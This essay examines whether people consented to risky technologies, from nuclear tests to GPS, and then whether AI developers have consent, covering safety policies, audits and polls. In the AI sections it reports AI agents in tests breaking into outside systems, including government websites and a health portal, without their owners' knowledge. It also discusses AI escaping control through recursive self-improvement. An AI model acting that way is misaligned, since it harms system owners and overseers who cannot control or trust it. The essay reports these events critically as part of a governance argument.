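Recombinant DNA is the best example of good results bringing acceptance, because most of the opposition faded as years passed without an accident. SCoPEx fits this explanation worst, because Harvard gave up the experiment after the Saami Council objected, even though it would have caused no lasting, discernible change to the atmosphere, as Young (2024) points out in *Who Can Govern from a House on Fire*. SCoPEx may be a weak counterexample, since it never took place and so had no results to judge. But GPS had decades of excellent results, and Europe and China still built their own systems.

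Acceptance might instead depend on the actor's power. Sputnik fits this best. Only two states could launch satellites in the first years, nobody could stop them, and their practice became law. The equatorial countries lacked such power, and their later claim to the geostationary orbit failed. Verity Harding, who writes on technology policy, has called space in the mid-twentieth century "a blank sheet for global norms". Simon Chesterman's review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) counters that it was never truly blank. States already controlled their airspace and could have tried to extend that control upwards, so the first launches helped settle whether it reached into space.

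The Marshall Islands case fits the power explanation worst. The United States, one of the world's most powerful states, obtained a "full settlement" from one of the smallest, but the dispute has continued for 40 years since. The tribunal ran out of money in 2009 with more than $23 million in injury awards and $2.2 billion in property awards unpaid, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) reported on the matter in *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024). The UN Human Rights Council (2026) then scheduled a debate for 1 October on a further report.

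Powerful states seem better at blocking rules than at winning acceptance. According to Young, the United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition to a Swiss proposal for a UN assessment of geoengineering in 2019. In 2024 the United States led the opposition to a narrower version, insisting on a purely scientific assessment, while African states wanted a mechanism to prevent use. The opposition kept the UN assembly from acting but did not persuade African states, whose environment ministers rejected solar geoengineering the following year. Weaker states can make rules without the strongest. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which campaigners and a small group of governments achieved despite American opposition. The United States never joined, but the ban has still influenced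 its conduct abroad.

A third possibility is that people accept what they could have avoided. TCP/IP fits this best, because whole university networks stayed out for years and then joined. Sputnik fits worst, because no country could avoid being overflown, yet nearly all accepted it. Overflight did them no harm they could notice, so they had little reason to want to avoid it.

The last explanation is that acceptance depends on giving the people affected a lasting say. This best fits the domain name system, where pressure for a UN takeover seems to have eased once the United States handed over its authority in 2016. Recombinant DNA fits worst, because the public accepted it almost everywhere even though few places outside Cambridge gave residents a vote on it.

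The 1963 test ban also fits this explanation poorly, because more than 100 states quickly signed a treaty that gave them an unequal say. The *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963) binds every party to an amendment once a majority, including the three original parties, has ratified it. Any government outside the original three could therefore be bound by a change it voted against. Most governments apparently cared more about ending the fallout than about the voting rules.

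Being able to vote for the government that pays may still affect how much money people get. The American scheme for downwinders, uranium miners and test workers has paid out nearly $2.9 billion, whereas the Marshall Islands' trust fund of $700 million has to serve all purposes, according to the physicians' organisation IPPNW (2026). The sums are not directly comparable, because the American scheme covers far more people and the islands have received other money. But the Pacific tests were far larger, and only the American claimants can vote for the Congress that provides the money.

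None of the four explanations covers every case, but in most cases acceptance depended on whether people could avoid the action and whether they thought it dangerous. When they could avoid it, as with TCP/IP, choosing to use it was enough. When they could not avoid it but saw little danger, as with Sputnik, governments soon agreed. When they could not avoid it and thought it dangerous, ending the action did more to win acceptance than payments or expert reviews, which mostly left the dispute unresolved. Recombinant DNA is the main exception, and there the danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. Nobody has offered everyone affected a lasting say in a dangerous action they could not avoid, so these cases don't show whether that would make it acceptable.

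### The argument from luck

Actors who point to good results may have been lucky. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family for a South Sea island in the hope of becoming a great artist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes his conclusion that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". The article rejects this because whether a decision was justified depends on what the person had reason to believe when making it. Success therefore does not justify a decision, even if later observers have nothing else to judge it by.

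In *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, Salow changes the story so that Gauguin takes the family savings to Las Vegas, bets everything on one roulette number and wins. He is glad he did it, but he is still to blame for the risk. An American roulette wheel has 38 numbers, so if 38 fathers made the same bet, about 37 families would be ruined and one would have a reason to approve.

A clean safety record can mislead in the same way. Lipsitch and Inglesby's first estimate of the chance of a pandemic from dangerous flu research went up to 0.1% per laboratory-year. If 30 laboratories worked for ten years at that risk, the chance of no pandemic would be:

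(1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 74%

A decade without incident would therefore be the most likely outcome even if that figure were right. It would be weak evidence that the risk was low, and it would not show that the researchers were entitled to take that risk.

Salow defends one kind of approval in hindsight, in which people judge a past choice using only the information available at the time, but by values they have since acquired. In his example, a couple adopts a boy with a cute smile instead of another boy who needs a home much more. They come to love their son and are glad of their choice. Salow thinks the choice remains wrong but that they should not feel remorse and, more tentatively, that others should not blame them. People who have built their work and friendships around the internet could approve of its beginnings in this way, without relying on a lucky outcome. But the boy the couple did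 not adopt has no such attachment, and neither do the people a new technology harms.

Results also affect how people judge an action. Adam Smith argued that praise and blame should depend on intentions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* notes that ordinary judgements also depend on what happens, and that luck affects even what people intend. The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely. It seems reasonable to judge whether an actor was entitled to take a risk by the information available at the time, and to judge what the actor owes by the result. Castle Bravo's unexpected yield was bad luck, but the test's commanders knew that some winds were blowing towards Rongelap.

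The argument from luck is weaker against GPS, because a service that has worked for decades owes little of its success to chance. The remaining objection to GPS is about who controls it.

### Nuclear governance as a model

Nuclear treaties are a popular model for governing new technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Young criticises the model because inequality is built into it, and because powerful states have a long history of displacing Indigenous and other marginalised people for their technologies without meaningful consultation.

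The first plan for international control of nuclear weapons, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, proposed that an international body should control nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. It failed, and Hatz cites the view that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as the product of a tacit partnership between the two superpowers, which both feared that many more states would acquire the bomb. Under the treaty, states that had already tested weapons promised not to share the technology, and the rest promised not to acquire weapons.

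Almost every state joined the treaty, so it is too strong to claim that nobody agreed to this inequality. But the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, so the other states can reasonably say they accepted only a temporary division. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa began an effort in 1998 that led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, as Gupta and colleagues recount. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

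Defenders of the older treaty can answer that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people expected in the 1960s. That result may well justify keeping the treaty, but it does not show that anyone consented to a lasting inequality.

### Limits of the comparison

Seventeen cases are too few to separate four overlapping explanations, and they are not a random sample. Disputes leave petitions, lawsuits and newspaper reports, whereas an action that nobody noticed or minded leaves little to study, so the table probably exaggerates how often people object. Americans carried out or paid for at least part of 12 of the actions, so some of the patterns may reflect American politics. The cases also influenced one another, since West Ford helped produce the duty to consult that now applies to other launches.

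The actions ranged in harm from a balloon flight with no measurable effect on the climate to bomb tests that spread fallout around the world. Hatz argues that comparing unlike technologies is still useful because we learn from finding out why a method would not transfer. The handover of the domain name root worked partly because one body could take over a single file. Nobody could hand over flu research in the same way, because many laboratories in different countries can do it.

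Whether people accepted an action also does not show whether it was right. Councillors in Alameda stopped the salt spray despite a reassuring safety review. The people of Bikini agreed to leave their atoll in 1946, and a survey that week would probably have shown that they accepted their removal.

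## The dispute over whether AI developers have consent

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and some of the people who run them think the technology could kill everyone. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share the concern. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, estimated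 the risk at more than 10% within the next decade.

With 8.2 billion people alive, Amodei's range implies an expected toll of 820 million to 2 billion deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby first estimated that a year of dangerous flu research in one laboratory had an expected toll of up to 1.4 million. The comparison is rough, because the flu figures start from records of real infections, while Amodei's range is a personal judgement about all AI developers together. Even if his lower figure were 100 times too high, the expected toll would still be about 8 million.

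Anthropic gave these warnings to investors in its prospectus. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that little of this concerns the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. People who think the risks are too high can decline to buy the shares, but they still face the danger.

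Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Marshall Islands' compensation fund ran out after paying a small part of the claims. After an AI catastrophe on the scale Anthropic describes, there might be no adequate fund at all, so developers could not rely on settling with the victims later.

### Effects on outsiders in 2026

In 2026, models from several developers entered real outside systems during tests. The owners learned of it later and had not agreed to take part, much as officials in Alameda had not agreed to host the salt spray. OpenAI reported in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent one of these breaches, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The known damage was small, and ordinary law handles such harm fairly well, because the owners can identify who is responsible and sue.

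The second example affects far more people. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately with unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these flaws.

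The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no other government in the statement. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The public heard only in December, and a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

There is a good case for this secrecy. Security researchers normally give those who can repair a flaw time to do so before publishing it, and the developers did not create these flaws. But people in every country rely on this cryptography, and the US government, which was told first, also runs the National Security Agency, which both breaks and protects codes. A bank in Nairobi or a ministry in Jakarta has to trust that the US government and two companies chose the right time to disclose the flaws. GPS users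 were in a similar position when only the Pentagon decided how accurate their signal would be.

### What Amodei and Altman say

In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Amodei told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always supported regulation. Cooper then asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he also calls AI development "an experiment" on which Anthropic is trying to put guardrails.

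In September 2026, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He writes that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also fears that a more capable version of the systems in that summer's most serious breach could cause catastrophic damage. He proposes starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempting a global agreement.

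The essay includes the sentence "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Around the same time, Amodei said in a television clip shared by Rupar (2026) that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology, and that the government and the public needed a stake.

The prospectus came six weeks after the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that Anthropic will accept the outside evaluators but won't slow down alone. He also reads recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, since the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic proceeds with enough care, but investors have paid for a plan that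 assumes it will proceed.

In October 2026, Sam Altman said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" for the sake of what AI can offer. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) criticises the remark. *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he excluded catastrophic risks and loss of control. With that exclusion, his claim is fairly ordinary, because societies accept deaths from cars and medicines. But governments set speed limits and license drugs, while the companies that profit from AI still make many of the judgements about which of its harms are tolerable.

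### The case that consent is missing

The journalist Garrison Lovely gives one of the fullest versions of this case. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues as follows:

1. The developers want to build a general substitute for human labour, and some of them think it could end in extinction.
2. For a technology that transformative, any legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build it at all.
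3. No such process took place, and Amodei and his rivals made the decision for everyone else.
4. When companies do consult the public, as Anthropic did with about 1,000 Americans on the principles its models should follow, they ask how to shape the systems and decide for themselves what to do with the answers.

The prospectus and Amodei's answer to Cooper make the first and third steps hard to dispute. The fourth is accurate about the exercises Lovely describes, and Amodei's own sentence about society having a say concerns how people use the technology. Lovely also predicts that no public would vote for this project if given the chance, but a public that heard about possible cures for cancer as well as the risk of extinction might vote for it.

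The argument depends mostly on its second step. Amodei's use of the word "experiment" supports that step, because researchers need consent before they experiment on people. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer extended that requirement to climate-altering geoengineering experiments because nobody can opt out of them. People also can't opt out of the risk from an AI system that might escape control, because an escape would endanger even those who had never used a computer.

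Waiting for consent until later is also a problem because nobody would be left to object if AI destroyed humanity, while many survivors would probably be glad that somebody built it if it did not. On Amodei's estimate, a majority could therefore approve in 75 to 90% of cases, whether or not the risk was worth taking. Van De Veer's objection that a person may die before giving the expected approval applies here to everyone at once.

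### Use as consent

Supporters of the developers can answer that people have already accepted AI by using it. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and most of them signed up by choice. People made the same argument about GPS and internet protocols.

TCP/IP is the precedent most favourable to AI developers, because British universities and others stayed out for years and then chose to join. While they stayed out, they also avoided most of the protocol's weaknesses. Someone who doesn't use ChatGPT avoids its mistakes, but could still lose a job to an AI system or be harmed when one attacks a hospital. Even if the number of users had doubled since 2025, about four fifths of the world's people would still not use it.

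Users agreed to little. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay has chosen that service but has not endorsed the next, more powerful system. Subscriptions help pay for that system, so users aren't mere bystanders. But ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, and Amodei told CBS in September that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). If he is right, early users could not have given informed approval.

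Users in late 2026 have less claim to ignorance of the risks than users in 2023, because the warnings are now in a public filing and on the evening news. Agency law does not excuse a principal who knows there is something to look into and chooses not to. But users still have no way to refuse the largest risk, because cancelling a subscription doesn't remove it.

### Technologies that people did vote on

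Another reply is that nobody voted on electricity, cars or the internet either. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* on the conservative website Townhall, cites Amodei's admission that nobody elected him and argues that this is acceptable.

The reply is mostly right as history, but there are exceptions. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear power station, and it never opened. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has extended several times. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a similar step with recombinant DNA research in 1976. All three decisions came after the technology existed but before it had spread locally, so a vote at that stage is possible.

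A better form of the reply is that everyone imposes small risks on strangers, by driving for example, and society would come to a halt if every stranger had to agree first. Some risks must therefore be acceptable without individual consent, and the dispute is about which. A line like the one Morrow and colleagues drew between small field tests and climate-altering experiments would leave most AI products to ordinary regulation. It would be hard to include a system among them if its own maker saw a one in ten chance that such technology would kill everyone.

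Defenders of AI developers could still answer that the estimates of extinction risk are too high. Many researchers think the risk is negligible and see AI as closer to the internet than to a bomb test. Amodei cannot use this defence, because he does not think the risk is negligible.

### A rival would build it anyway

Developers mostly argue that somebody else will build the technology if they don't. Amodei writes in his September essay that not building it either denies humanity the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. In January, he had described humanity's passage through this period as "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) disagrees, writing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what is profitable.

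The argument would justify an action even if everyone affected opposed it, so it is not evidence of consent. It is a claim that the harm would happen regardless, and so depends on how much one developer's withdrawal would change. Suppose the total risk is 15% and withdrawal would cut it by a tenth of a percentage point. With 8.2 billion people at stake, that developer's participation would add:

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million expected deaths

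If the developer's caution instead made the whole industry a tenth of a percentage point safer, it would save the same number of lives. Anthropic believes it improves the odds, while its critics believe it speeds up the race. Nobody can reliably measure which is right, and a difference in risk too small to detect would still mean a very large number of lives.

The belief that rivals will proceed can also be self-fulfilling. Each of five companies could continue only because it expects the other four to, even if all five would prefer to stop together. The nuclear powers were in this position when their moratorium collapsed in 1961, but two years later they agreed to ban the tests they could verify. Gain-of-function research is a less hopeful precedent, because many laboratories in many countries can do it cheaply.

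Advanced AI lies between these cases. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, which makes an agreement easier to reach, but nobody yet has instruments that monitor training runs as well as existing ones detect explosions in the air. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. This weakens the claim that American rivals would never slow down, but it does not show what Chinese developers would do.

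The argument that rivals would act anyway is strongest for the cryptography findings. In their joint statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could well find them too. Finding them early lets defenders replace the vulnerable systems, whereas building a more powerful model does not directly protect the public from a rival's model.

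In November, Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He was rejecting the idea that AI should govern people. But his own argument for building AI before anyone has agreed to it, so that authoritarian states don't build it first, also appeals to security, and so has trouble meeting the same standard.

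### Whether governments could stop it

The last reply is that elected governments can intervene, so their decision to let the work continue counts as a form of public consent. This argument resembles the claim that governments accepted satellites because they did not protest against Sputnik.

Some governments have acted on AI. The European Union's AI Act, which an elected parliament approved in 2024, has since August 2025 imposed duties on companies that sell large general-purpose models in Europe. Lawmakers who regulate a product have at least considered whether to allow it. In the United States, six companies agreed to voluntary commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026.

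The American government's dispute with Anthropic makes it hard to argue that governments are powerless. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court called the government's actions retaliatory in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. However, the government used its power to seek fewer limits on its own military's use of AI, and did not ask the public whether anyone should build it.

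Government inaction shows approval only if governments could have acted in time, and Amodei doubts that they can keep up. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Lovely quotes him as saying in February that representative governments might one day contribute to the principles for Claude, but that he wouldn't do this now because legislation is so slow. A developer who holds that view cannot also treat the lack of a ban as a considered decision. Governments may also lack the facts. Castro relays a report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have asked whether some internal models are safe to release.

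Americans make up about 4% of the world's people, so even a deliberate decision by Congress would leave out almost everyone. Amodei has some sympathy with this point. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he feared abuse by any single government and preferred some form of "joint governance" by several democracies, which he thought would take years. Such an arrangement would have a wider mandate than any one country could give. But he also spoke of "the right combination of governments", and a developer who chooses which governments qualify is doing what Washington did in 2014, when it decided who could take over the internet's domain name root.

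Buying shares does not give people a say either. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as leaving the company largely under its founders' control indefinitely, through a special class of share.

### What the polls measure

Polls come closest to asking the public directly, but most of the 2026 questions were about something narrower. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that year, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, only 14% were comfortable with one nearby, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Castro presents these figures as part of a national backlash against AI. They show a serious local grievance, but many people who use electricity would also object to a power station near their homes. Castro also cites a November survey by USC Annenberg, a communication school, that found broad support for greater oversight, which people can want either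 because they oppose AI or because they want it to succeed.

The wording of a survey question matters even more when it includes a trade-off. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Almost as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Both AI companies and their critics could cite this survey to support their positions.

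Most of these polls also cover only Americans, who are unusually worried. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A majority in either country, for or against a project, would therefore be poor evidence of what the world thinks.

### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the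 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 other people later added their names.

Developers now proceed unless someone stops them, whereas the statement's signatories would have them wait until the public agrees. The two conditions are separate, so a system that every expert thought safe would still need public support. This requirement addresses Lovely's complaint that companies never ask whether to build. But the signatories did not specify who would measure public support, in which countries, or how much would be enough.

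The institute published the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what the answer means. The 64% includes both people who would agree once safety and control were proven and people who would always refuse. The answer also does not specify what would count as proof.

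Polls about superintelligence are also hard to time, because people asked before it exists have to imagine it. If the poll waits until companies have released something close to it, respondents' work and news would already depend on AI, and some might ask a chatbot how to answer. The results would then be subject to Chwang's problem, in which the action itself produces the approval.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly should set the pace, with members who represent humanity's diversity and are independent of both the companies and national governments. Members could hear evidence and question experts, as the residents of Cambridge did in 1976, so their answers would be better informed than answers to a poll. It is less clear whether they could consent for anyone else. Cambridge's board reported to an elected council that could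 pass a law, and no comparable body exists for the world.

Someone would also have to set the approval threshold beforehand. Palau's constitution required 75% approval for its compact with the United States because of the nuclear provisions. In a 1986 referendum, about 72% voted in favour, so the compact failed. Voters later lowered the requirement to a simple majority, and in 1993 the compact passed with about 68%.

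## What AI developers could do to gain consent, and how it could be abused

No institution can consent to advanced AI on behalf of everyone the technology might harm. Developers can still give outsiders part of what consent would give them, such as the facts, a share of the gains or the power to refuse. Governments and companies tried most of these methods in the earlier cases. Developers can also use any of these methods as a substitute for consent, and asking one question about each method usually shows whether they are doing so.

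### Promises, and who can enforce them

France's 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests had force because the International Court of Justice treated it as binding, but AI developers can withdraw most of their promises.

The main kind of voluntary commitment is the safety framework, a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one by a summit in France in February 2025, and four more joined later. Nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline. By March 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

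Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the policy's third version, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

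Anthropic made the promise, interpreted it and cancelled it, and nobody outside the company had a right to object. Odysseus, by contrast, stayed tied to the mast because his crew controlled the ropes and had orders to ignore him if he asked to be released.

The change has a reasonable defence. If rivals carry on, one company's pause may do little for the world, and a promise that its makers no longer expect to keep misleads people. People may also have understood the old promise differently, since readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's defence of the new policy, disagreed about whether such commitments had ever meant stopping alone. These arguments support changing the policy, but they also show how little outsiders could rely on it.

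Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website, most with the changes marked, so critics can see what it withdrew. The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), offers a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. By 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its fifth version in under five months.

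The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought a government into the promise. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems.
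2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to hold the board committee meetings by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

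Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction. The Justice Department has since given the controls a little legal weight. On the day the companies agreed the dates, it issued guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at AI companies, and officials highlighted independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). A company with weak controls might therefore fare worse in a prosecution, but prosecutors would first need another offence to charge.

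The government is also an unreliable enforcer of any promise to slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that weeks before the signing, Trump threatened the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Rivals who agree to slow down may also break competition law. Austin sees the Accord's approval of regular safety meetings as a soft waiver of that law, one the administration could stop honouring whenever it disliked what the companies agreed.

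A developer making an honest promise names an outsider who can go to court or impose a penalty if it is broken, and gives notice before changing the terms. Developers can abuse promises by making them to win trust while they are easy to keep, then dropping them when keeping them would require a sacrifice. None of the promises above clearly meets the standard for an honest promise, though American state laws, discussed below, have started to make some of them enforceable.

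### Outside review, and who can stop a release

The American board that reviewed the H5N1 experiments saw them only after researchers had made the viruses. Reviewers of AI now get access earlier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR used this independence within weeks. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it criticised the company's own August risk report for understating the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that the public cannot check METR's conclusion and that the company under review decided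 which evidence to remove.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce had earlier discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which OpenAI had not noticed, according to Görgen. Hiring the group that caught the problem is a good sign, provided Transluce remains as free as before to publish findings that embarrass OpenAI.

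These reviewers can warn people about a model but cannot stop its release. The Accord's auditors will have the same limit, and the companies choose them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion article by a professional auditor, argues for rules on who may do this work, because careless auditors could otherwise undercut careful ones. Auditors would gain business from such rules, but the concern is sound, since a company that pays for its own review can look for a lenient auditor.

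In August, the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation. The power to block releases is the strongest that anyone outside the companies holds. Without published criteria, though, nobody can tell whether officials use it to protect the public or to favour a company, and people in other countries have no influence over it.

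Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would have no government oversight. It is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are undecided.

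Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. In finance, FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and the SEC supervises FINRA. Austin argues that self-regulation in finance works only because of that supervision, which the new authority would lack.

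李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of openly available models, while some people fear that the standards will keep smaller competitors out. The working group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although the group had not yet approached everyone on it. If she took the post, she would be both a leading reviewer of the companies and an adviser to the body they fund.

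The incident rules will show how serious the authority is. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, the company told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September, and days later it published its own reporting protocol with a list of incidents that omitted this one.

In an honest review, someone other than the company decides what to redact, a public authority gets an unredacted copy, and either the reviewer or that authority can hold back a release. If the company controls all three, the reviewer is only a paid adviser, even if the advice is good.

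### Public input, and whether the answer can be no

The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could have told its city council to keep recombinant DNA research out. Companies that consult the public on AI have asked smaller questions than whether the work should go ahead.

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training, and trained a test model on it. The exercise was called Collective Constitutional AI, and in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, about serving people with disabilities, to Claude's own constitution. Lovely calls such exercises little more than "market research", which is a fair description of a consultation about a product's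 behaviour. Holding one is fine, but citing it later as public agreement to building the product would be an abuse.

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would decide on the pace of development itself. They base it on the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. The hunters would all prefer a share of a stag, but they can catch one only if everyone stays at their posts, and a hunter who loses faith in the others leaves to catch a hare alone. Landemore and Tang think the companies and countries racing to build AI are in this position and need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. In their view, evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply.

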